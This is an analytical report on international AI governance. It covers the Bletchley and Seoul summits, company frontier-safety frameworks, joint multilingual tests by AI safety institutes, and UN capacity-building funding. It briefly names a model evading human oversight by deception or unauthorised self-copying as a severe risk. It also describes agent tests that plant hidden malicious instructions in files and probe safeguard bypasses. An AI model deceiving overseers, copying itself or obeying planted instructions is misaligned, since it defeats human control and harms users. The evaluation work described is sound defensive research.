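The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has a wider scope than the paper that preceded it. It mentions AI already used in housing, employment and justice, and lists fairness, privacy and bias among the issues governments need to address. It also expresses hope that AI will help with health, education, food security and the UN's development goals. But its detailed commitments are mostly about frontier AI.

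The Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, because people may misuse them and because they may not follow human intentions. Nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. The signatories are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on these risks, to include more countries, and to support an international network of research on frontier safety.

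Under the Bletchley Declaration, developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing, but the signatories only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The text has no deadline, inspector or penalty. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), a critique from a Global South perspective, credits Bletchley with a rule that developers must prove models safe before deployment, but the Declaration contains no such rule.

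The Bletchley Declaration addresses capacity-building in part of one sentence, where the signatories "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. They do not say who will provide the help. Britain's five objectives for the summit had not mentioned capacity-building, so other governments may have asked for the passage.

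| | Frontier safety | Capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 500 words | One sentence of 60 words |
| Strongest verb | "resolve" | "welcome" |
| Planned work | Shared research, national policies, further summits | None |
| Who should act | Governments and developers | Not specified |
| Money | None | None |

The word count covers the passages that deal directly with frontier risk, developers' duties and the follow-up agenda. Length is a crude measure, and the difference in planned work matters more. Neither frontier safety nor capacity-building received a binding commitment, but a diplomat who wanted to discuss frontier safety in 2024 could cite an agreed agenda and an expected meeting. One who wanted money for data centres or training could cite only a sentence of approval.

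The frontier agenda includes some capacity-building under another name: testing tools, evaluation methods and "relevant public sector capability" in the signatories' own countries. Governments at Bletchley therefore accepted that safety requires trained officials and equipment, but they made no plan to pay for these in countries that could not afford them.

### The objections in 2023

Before the summit, Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in an LSE blog post that its focus on hypothetical disasters suited the AI industry and ignored countries where AI was already doing damage. In Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, residents were fighting a planned Google data centre that would use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. In Kenya, workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling disturbing material for AI training. He also noted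 that China had launched its own global AI governance initiative two weeks earlier and was encouraging developing countries to take part.

Some of the invited guests objected too. Twelve organisations and individuals at the summit signed a statement, published by the AI Now Institute, that asked governments to prioritise regulating the full range of AI harms. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Chinasa Okolo, who later co-wrote the study of Global Majority participation discussed above. They pointed to software that sets workers' pay, decides who receives benefits or identifies people at borders. They argued that a decade of evidence already justified independent testing, legal liability and penalties, and that building institutions to deal with these harms would also prepare society for future ones.

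The statement complained that only a few civil society groups had been invited, and called for more voices from outside the Global North. It also warned that treating a small part of the industry as the main experts would concentrate power further. It said companies should not "mark their own homework", so independent evaluators needed access on terms set by regulators and researchers.

The signatories were mainly concerned about deployment risk and wanted regulation to address it. They did not ask for cheaper computing power or help for developing countries to build AI, so anyone who wants capacity-building without new rules cannot easily cite the statement in support. Their demand for independent testing also applies to frontier models, so they objected to the narrow focus of frontier safety work and to industry's influence over it, but not to the work itself.

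### Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its official themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the subject had broadened within seven months.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts from the meeting. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, in which they promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders". The same ten countries had discussed testing on the second day at Bletchley Park. In an annex, the leaders said they intended to create a network for AI safety science "among key partners".

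Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico, signed a longer statement. China attended the summit but did not sign. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a list of participants, includes only one African government, Rwanda, and none from Latin America. The list may be incomplete, as the Bletchley guest list was when it left out Chile. If it is accurate, four of the five African and Latin American signatories did not attend the summit.

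The ministers made capacity-building a firmer commitment. They were "committed to promoting AI education", including through capacity-building and digital literacy, and recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries. They promised to make it easier for small firms, universities and individuals to obtain AI resources. They also asked that safety tests take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which would help testers find faults like those in the mobile-money scam described earlier.

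The safety section was still more specific, giving two examples of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit in France. The sections on innovation and inclusivity had no equivalent deadline and no budget.

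### What the companies promised

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies. Sixteen organisations signed at first:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
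- **Canada:** Cohere
- **France:** Mistral AI
- **China:** Zhipu, now called Z.ai

Four more joined later: Magic, Nvidia, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which took place in February 2025. In the framework, the company would explain how it would:

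1. assess severe risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
3. choose safeguards to keep the risk below those thresholds
4. respond if a model reached a threshold

A company might decide, for example, that no model may give a beginner substantial help in making a pathogen. If testers found that a new model could, the company would add safeguards and test it again. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to stop, because the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

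The companies could set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. The text defines a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters. The companies also promised to share with their home governments some sensitive information that they would not publish. Rwanda could read a company's public framework, but only a home government had an explicit claim to the confidential details. Companies also had to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that it involved none.

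### What the companies have done since

Most signatories had published something by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

| Published by March 2025 | Organisations |
|---|---|
| A safety framework, in xAI's case a draft | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
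| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework as of November 2025. Zhipu and Mistral still had not done so by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed.

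*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much better frameworks were already feasible.

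Many of the weaknesses were in the wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, or would take it "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is hard when the company defines its limits vaguely. Stelling and colleagues caution that AI risk management is young and that they scored documents rather than conduct. There is less evidence about conduct, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. It recommends that they hire outside reviewers to check.

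Some commitments have also weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul promise to stop, the strongest in the text, has no exception for competition, though a company might reasonably fear that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful rival.

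The institute's judgement is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models even though their users can add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral's criticism of the grades may be fair, but it does not explain why the company never published the framework it promised.

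The companies' record supports the civil society groups' warning about companies assessing themselves. Even so, the commitments made it possible to identify which companies had broken them, and most large American developers now have a public document that outsiders can judge them against.

### Which governments gained

Britain, as host, gained the most. It launched an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to build what a minister's statement to Parliament called "public sector capability" for testing and research. But even Britain depended on the companies' goodwill. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not given the institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

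Governments with legal power over the developers could later turn the frameworks into obligations. The EU has a market that developers want to keep, and many of the companies are based in California. Stelling and colleagues describe both cases. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Some companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the summit probably helped make them normal.

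The other signatories gained mainly information. Any government can read the published frameworks and the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. If British testers find a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it, people in Nairobi are safer too. But Kenya, which signed at both summits, gained no testing team, no access to unreleased models and no money to pay for either. If a model gave dangerous answers in Swahili, Kenyan officials would still have to persuade the developer or a better-equipped government to investigate.

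## The safety institutes: who decides what is tested

Six months after the Seoul summit, Kenya joined a group of governments that test AI models together. In 2025 the group tested models in Swahili, among other languages. Kenyan officials helped write and mark the tests, but there is no public record of them running one.

### Ten members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) notes that the signatories were still largely from the Global North. Institutes and government offices then launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined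 without having signed the statement, while Germany and Italy signed it but are not separate members.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called its members "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" in its mission statement (2024). The members develop shared testing methods and try them out in joint exercises. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government gave the network's purpose as measuring the capabilities of advanced AI, and argued that people must trust AI before they will adopt it.

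In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable, finding out the most a model can do, and keeping records. The French institute separately advised evaluators with little money or staff to start with the decision a test should inform, run a quick check, and test further only if that check finds something.

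The institutes' resources are harder to establish. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget at $10 million and the staff at a few dozen people, but cites no source for either figure. An average would also hide large differences between institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. The reports on the two most recent joint exercises credit the same four Kenyan contributors.

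### How a choice of tests defines safety

To test a model for safety, someone has to choose which harms to look for, write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. The result is usually a percentage, which people can quote without knowing about those choices.

The network's multilingual exercise, for example, covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A model did well if it refused to help with a burglary or a pirated film. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records a different kind of failure, which Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described at a meeting in New Delhi. In some local languages, the phrase a pregnant woman uses to say her waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that took this literally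 could miss a medical emergency. It could still get full marks in the exercise, because none of the five categories covers medical misunderstanding.

The marking scheme matters as well. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One question tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was harmless. In a later exercise, annotators had to decide whether an AI system may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A strict privacy rule would fail the system, but many patients would want the doctor to know who they are.

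Adan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control over a test. An institute may set the rules, including which harms to test for and how to score the results. It may contribute tasks and translations under someone else's rules. Or it may control the computers and access to the models. A government that only contributes tasks can add its own examples of fraud, but it cannot decide that a missed medical emergency counts as a safety failure.

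### Systems that nobody audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, argue that the institutes were set up to do the wrong job. They are concerned about systems that already decide who gets welfare, a hospital bed or a job interview, and they write that the institutes' mandates don't include monitoring such systems. Northern institutes have the same limitation, but Northern countries have other forms of scrutiny.

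Researchers found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade. By comparison, 234 public-sector algorithms have been identified in Latin America alone. The researchers found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

One of their own audits shows how flaws in a model can go unnoticed. An unnamed Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children and produce monthly lists for caseworkers. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a programme that separated children from their families, because it could predict that outcome best. It therefore prioritised children who resembled past cases and overlooked those the authorities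 had never noticed. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of both training and testing.

The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, meaning that if you picked one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model would give the first a higher score 94% of the time. But at the threshold for sending an alert, the model found only 73% of the children who were separated. About three children in 1,000 were separated, and the system flagged roughly the top 5% of scores. Out of 10,000 children, it would therefore flag about 500, including 22 of the 30 who would be separated.

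A frontier safety test would not have found these faults, because they came from the government's records and the choice of what to predict. The institution that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never released it.

Some of the paper's claims about the institutes are less reliable than its audits.

| Claim by Galdon Clavell and Magaard | What other documents show |
|---|---|
| The network has 11 members | It lists ten |
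| Two members, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South | This depends on counting Singapore, a high-income country; Kenya's technology envoy counts only Kenya |
| The institutes monitor only frontier models and risks such as biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and election interference | Joint tests have also covered fraud, privacy, ordinary crime and copyright, partly on small open-weight models |
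| The institutes do not monitor systems in use | No joint test examined a system in use |
| The *International AI Safety Report* was the network's first report | The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, a year before the network began |

Their comparison between regions is also uneven. For the Global South they count published audits, but for the United Kingdom they count the 524 companies that sell AI assurance, without saying how many audits those companies have published. They have an interest in the outcome too, since they want funders to require independent evaluation, which would bring work to organisations like theirs. Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

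The main criticism still holds. A ministry that wants to know whether its welfare algorithm overlooks poor families will get little help from the network's tests. It might get more from guidance that Singapore's institute published in 2026 on testing whole systems, including how people use them. But someone still has to run the tests, and a data protection authority or national auditor may be better placed to do that than a safety institute.

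### Two joint tests in many languages

The institutes' joint tests in 2025 are the best evidence that their work extends beyond English and catastrophic risk. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ordinary chatbot answers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search.

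| | Chatbot test (February 2025) | Agent test (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Harms | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, bypassing of safeguards | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with separate tests of cybersecurity |
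| Size | Up to 699 questions per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of safe results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between automated and human marking | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% with one automated judge, 23–41% with the other |

In the chatbot test, the institutes translated English questions into nine languages and had native speakers check the translations. Singapore put the questions to the two models, and a third model marked the answers. Human annotators from each institute then marked the same answers, and their marks decided the results.

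English was usually slightly ahead, and the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The exception was privacy, where English did worse than several other languages. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them. In this category, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili.

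Models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful help. The automated judge often accepted these answers because of the warning, but the human annotators rejected them.

The results come from one run per language, with few annotators, and many questions still contained English or Japanese names and references. The models were small compared with the most capable ones even in 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. But the institutes published the questions and the testing software, so another government could repeat the tests on a current model if it had speakers of each language to mark the answers.

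Some tasks in the agent test were harmful, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were easy to mishandle, such as a request to post several messages, one of which contained a password. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, so safety in this test included being useful.

This makes the low scores hard to interpret. Agents often failed harmless tasks because they could not use the tools properly (about 30% of cases in English), so a pass rate of 46% does not mean the agent did something dangerous 54% of the time. English had a small overall lead, at about 40%, but this came from the larger model, and no language was consistently safer across kinds of task. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction.

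The automated judges' marks differed from human ones most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Automated marking makes testing cheap, so proper testing costs more in languages where that marking is unreliable. Countries where people speak such languages often have the smallest testing budgets.

### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each institute did in the network's three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. It included results in Swahili and Yoruba, but there is no documented African role in analysing them.

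In the 2025 chatbot test, Kenya marked and analysed the Swahili answers. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently. In the agent test, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they required. This brought a Kenyan concern into an international test, but Kenya's tasks were only ten of the 156, and Singapore ran them and set the scoring.

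Four institutes contributed substantially to designing the agent test without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not also run models. National income only partly explains this, because Canada did not run models in any of the exercises either. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. An institute with a small staff could reasonably decide to spend its time writing fraud tasks rather than maintaining a testing platform.

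Still, a useful test can run on modest equipment. The same study covers 12 African evaluation projects, including one by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that measured how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise two African languages. That project took about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. A Barcelona-led study of software for reading pregnancy scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied the scans but lacked specialist staff and a say in the research, and no African institution designed the study or analysed the results.

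Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the shortage of testing is mainly a funding problem. Adan and colleagues call it a control problem that more resources on the same terms would not solve. The two views overlap, because the terms of funding affect how much control researchers have. Sunbird AI had a foundation grant that no technology company could withdraw, and it controlled its test from design to publication. AfroBench and IrokoBench, two of the other projects, relied on several short-term packages of free computing, so the African researchers who designed the tests might be unable to repeat them when a new model came out.

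Adan and colleagues propose that every institute in a joint test should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would cost more and make the results harder to compare. But an institute that had led its own test could run it again the following year, when the others had moved on to something else.

### English and other languages

The Scientific Panel's brief of November 2026 gives language as one reason why access to AI does not guarantee that a country will benefit. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, describes evidence that AI performs substantially worse in many under-represented languages. A model's protections are also easier to bypass in some languages with little training data.

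The joint tests support this only in part. In Swahili, the models' biggest weakness was that their safeguards could be bypassed, but they did about as badly in Japanese and Korean, which have far more text available for training. The amount of training text in a language may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards work in it. But the tests covered only two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the Panel drew on a wider body of research.

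Performance and safety can fail separately. One model in the agent test replied in the right language almost every time, while the other did so only about half the time in Telugu. In the chatbot test, a question in Telugu about a Japanese man's family produced invented facts about him, followed by a passage in English about an American actress. That answer is useless but not obviously dangerous. The institutes had to add a "not applicable" label for cases that did not fit their definition of safety.

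AI models can perform poorly in a language even if it has many speakers. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but Canada's institute cites research that found models' performance in Cantonese and English differed by around 20%. Translation software also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct much of the test. The problem extends to speech and images. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits in India, which found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test data.

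Some of the measured gap may come from the tests. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks were adapted from English. A model might fail because it handles the language poorly, or because the translated question is awkward or relies on an American setting. The Panel's brief suggests developing test sets with native speakers, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

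Chenai Chair, a representative of Masakhane, a community that develops language technology for Africa, said in New Delhi that it is working on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Nobody will soon test a frontier model in all of them, so someone has to choose which come first. In the joint tests, the choice depended partly on which languages the institutes' staff could speak. The tests included Telugu and Hindi, even though India is not a member, but not Hausa or Amharic.

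### Who shapes the International AI Safety Report

The institutes also have a role in one of the two large evidence reports that governments rely on. The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is part of the British institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

Governments influence the report mainly through an advisory panel, which shapes the report's scope and reviews drafts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. Australia, for instance, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues state that these independent experts had full discretion over the content. A government can therefore argue for including a subject but cannot veto a finding.

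The countries on the panel are nearly the same as those at Bletchley Park. IISD's list adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits the United States and Britain, though Britain is presumably the 29th country. It includes the same three African countries and again none from the Caribbean. Britain's guest list for a two-day meeting thus largely determined which governments could shape the scope of a scientific report more than two years later, although the UN's nominee could speak for a wider group.

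The risks in the report range from cyberattacks to unreliable answers, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, so it is not only about catastrophe. But it covers only general-purpose AI, so it would exclude the child-welfare model, which does a single job.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that the 2025 edition set no research directions for evaluating AI in the Global South. This is a little unfair, because the series summarises evidence and does not recommend specific policies for any region. It would be fairer to criticise the report's scope, since a minister who relied on it alone would learn a great deal about chatbots and very little about the scoring systems that ministries already use.

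### A research network in the Global South

In February 2026 a group of research organisations launched their own network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, at the New Delhi summit. In the launch session it was called the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, the Global Center on AI Governance and International Innovation Corps.

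Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that civil society groups could fill some of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can see harms that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in recording incidents
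- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

These projects start from the setting in which people use a system, so they answer much of the deployment critique. They also define safety more broadly than the joint tests do, including harms that no test of refusals would catch. Chair gave the example of a farming tool that speaks with a man's voice, which she said could increase the risk of violence against the women who use it in places with high gender inequality.

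The new network's founders are research and civil society organisations, so they cannot order a company or ministry to cooperate. Amnesty International, a far larger organisation, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access to it. Digital Watch reports that Microsoft offered investment in infrastructure and shared data. That would be useful, but if the network depended on Microsoft's computers, it might hesitate to publish a harsh assessment of Microsoft's products.

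Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras warned at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate and focus on problems that cross borders. The Global Center on AI Governance, for example, lists a separate African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in its 2025–2026 annual report. Such groups could share test questions and trained annotators, which are scarce, while each country decides which systems to examine.

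The project on government purchasing may be the quickest way to gain some authority. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe", but a buyer can create one. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to pay for a chatbot until local speakers had tested it on the phrases pregnant women actually use, without needing a safety institute or access to an unreleased model.

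## Capacity-building at the United Nations: from resolutions to a proposed fund

To use its buying power in this way, a health ministry needs staff who can design a test and a budget to pay them. The UN is the obvious place to ask for that help because every state has a seat there. In two resolutions on AI adopted in 2024, the General Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to develop, use and govern the technology. By late 2026 these efforts had produced a plan for a global fund but had apparently not raised any money.

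### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, four months after the Bletchley Park summit. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) named 55 sponsors, including ten African states but neither China nor India. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 120 states had co-sponsored the text by the time the Assembly adopted it on 21 March.

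The British government had limited "safety" at Bletchley Park to misuse and loss of control of frontier models. The Assembly used "safe, secure and trustworthy" for systems that, among other qualities, are reliable and explainable and respect privacy and human rights. A welfare algorithm that nobody can explain would fail this definition even if it posed no catastrophic risk. The Assembly encouraged states to promote testing before deployment and to let users and outsiders report faults, misuse and incidents. It also called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

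In a long passage on aid, the Assembly called for developing countries to receive training, infrastructure, technology and financing, as well as help with regulating AI and buying it well. It set no deadline and did not specify how much money should be provided or who should pay.

China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the March resolution "more general" and said that China's focused on capacity-building. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages states to share knowledge, train workers and set up joint laboratories and training centres. The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to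 report back on the difficulties that developing countries face, which ensured that the subject would return to its agenda.

| | March 2024, led by the United States | July 2024, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | Over 120 | Over 140 |
| Adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |
| Testing of models | Encouraged before deployment and use | No clause |
| Reporting of incidents | Encouraged, by users and third parties | No clause |
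| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply | States must respect them, with no call to stop using any system |
| Aid to developing countries | Training, technology, financing, regulation, purchasing | Training, technology, financing, joint laboratories, centres |
| Amount of money | None | None |
| Report requested | None | One, from the secretary-general |

The sponsors differ less than the titles suggest. The American resolution from March has a full set of aid clauses, and the Chinese resolution from July includes measures against algorithmic bias. The more important difference is in the kind of aid. The American resolution treats regulation and purchasing as skills that poorer countries need help to acquire, while the Chinese resolution does not mention regulators.

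Neither resolution obliges anyone to provide anything. In both, states supported technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology can refuse to share it. Both also refer to a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The March resolution includes the phrase in a long paragraph on the private sector, while the July resolution makes it a separate appeal to the international community. Ambassador Fu was objecting at the time to an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI, so the appeal was obviously useful to China. The United States supported the text anyway, perhaps because it was not binding.

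Frontier safety is almost entirely absent. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when she introduced the March text, but the specific danger she described was AI-generated content in elections. The resolution does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. It comes closest in a clause on sharing information about the benefits and risks of AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". Both resolutions exclude military AI.

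The UN's wider membership probably explains part of this. A text that passes without a vote has to be acceptable to nearly everyone, and few of the 193 member states had a position on frontier models in early 2024. The United States also had less reason to raise the subject at the UN when it could discuss it with a smaller group in Seoul two months later. The published texts can't show whether anyone proposed a clause on frontier risk and failed to get it included.

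### What the Global Digital Compact asked for

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, at the Summit of the Future. They agreed in the compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

The states agreed to less on funding. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had just recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum level of capacity for every country. The states did not endorse the fund, but asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page tracking the Compact, reproduces the wording of this request, and Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary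 financing options for AI capacity building* traces it to paragraph 63 of the Compact.

The wording limited what António Guterres, the secretary-general, could propose. The word "voluntary" ruled out a levy on member states. His proposal also had to complement the UN's existing funds, and the Assembly had promised only to consider it. He submitted his report in July 2025, and the UN now lists this milestone as completed. The milestone was to submit the report, so it counts as completed even if the fund has no money.

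### What capacity consists of and what it costs

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres divided capacity into two groups. The "foundations" are computing power (with the electricity and internet connections it needs), data, models and skills. The "enablers" are a national strategy and international cooperation. Regulators have no separate heading, but he discussed their training as part of the national strategy.

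Connectivity is probably the most expensive item. Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, estimated in 2020 that connecting everyone aged ten or over to broadband by 2030 would cost about $428 billion. That is more than 140 times the largest sum Guterres has requested for AI capacity, so others would have to pay for most of the cables and masts.

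Computing power is easier to share. Mills reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It isn't clear whether this includes chips rented from foreign cloud companies. Guterres recommended that the least prepared countries use a small amount of local equipment supplemented by cloud services. This approach needs less money at the start than a national data centre.

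AI skills range from designing models to using a finished tool in an office. Guterres suggested teaching them at local universities and giving graduates incentives to stay. In 2024, 59% of member states had no AI strategy. The figure was 84% among the least developed countries, the UN's official category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies.

Guterres estimated that a fund would need an initial $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years to start providing these items, which he collectively called the "minimum irreducible AI capacity". He did not estimate the cost of each item. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided this money equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million in total.

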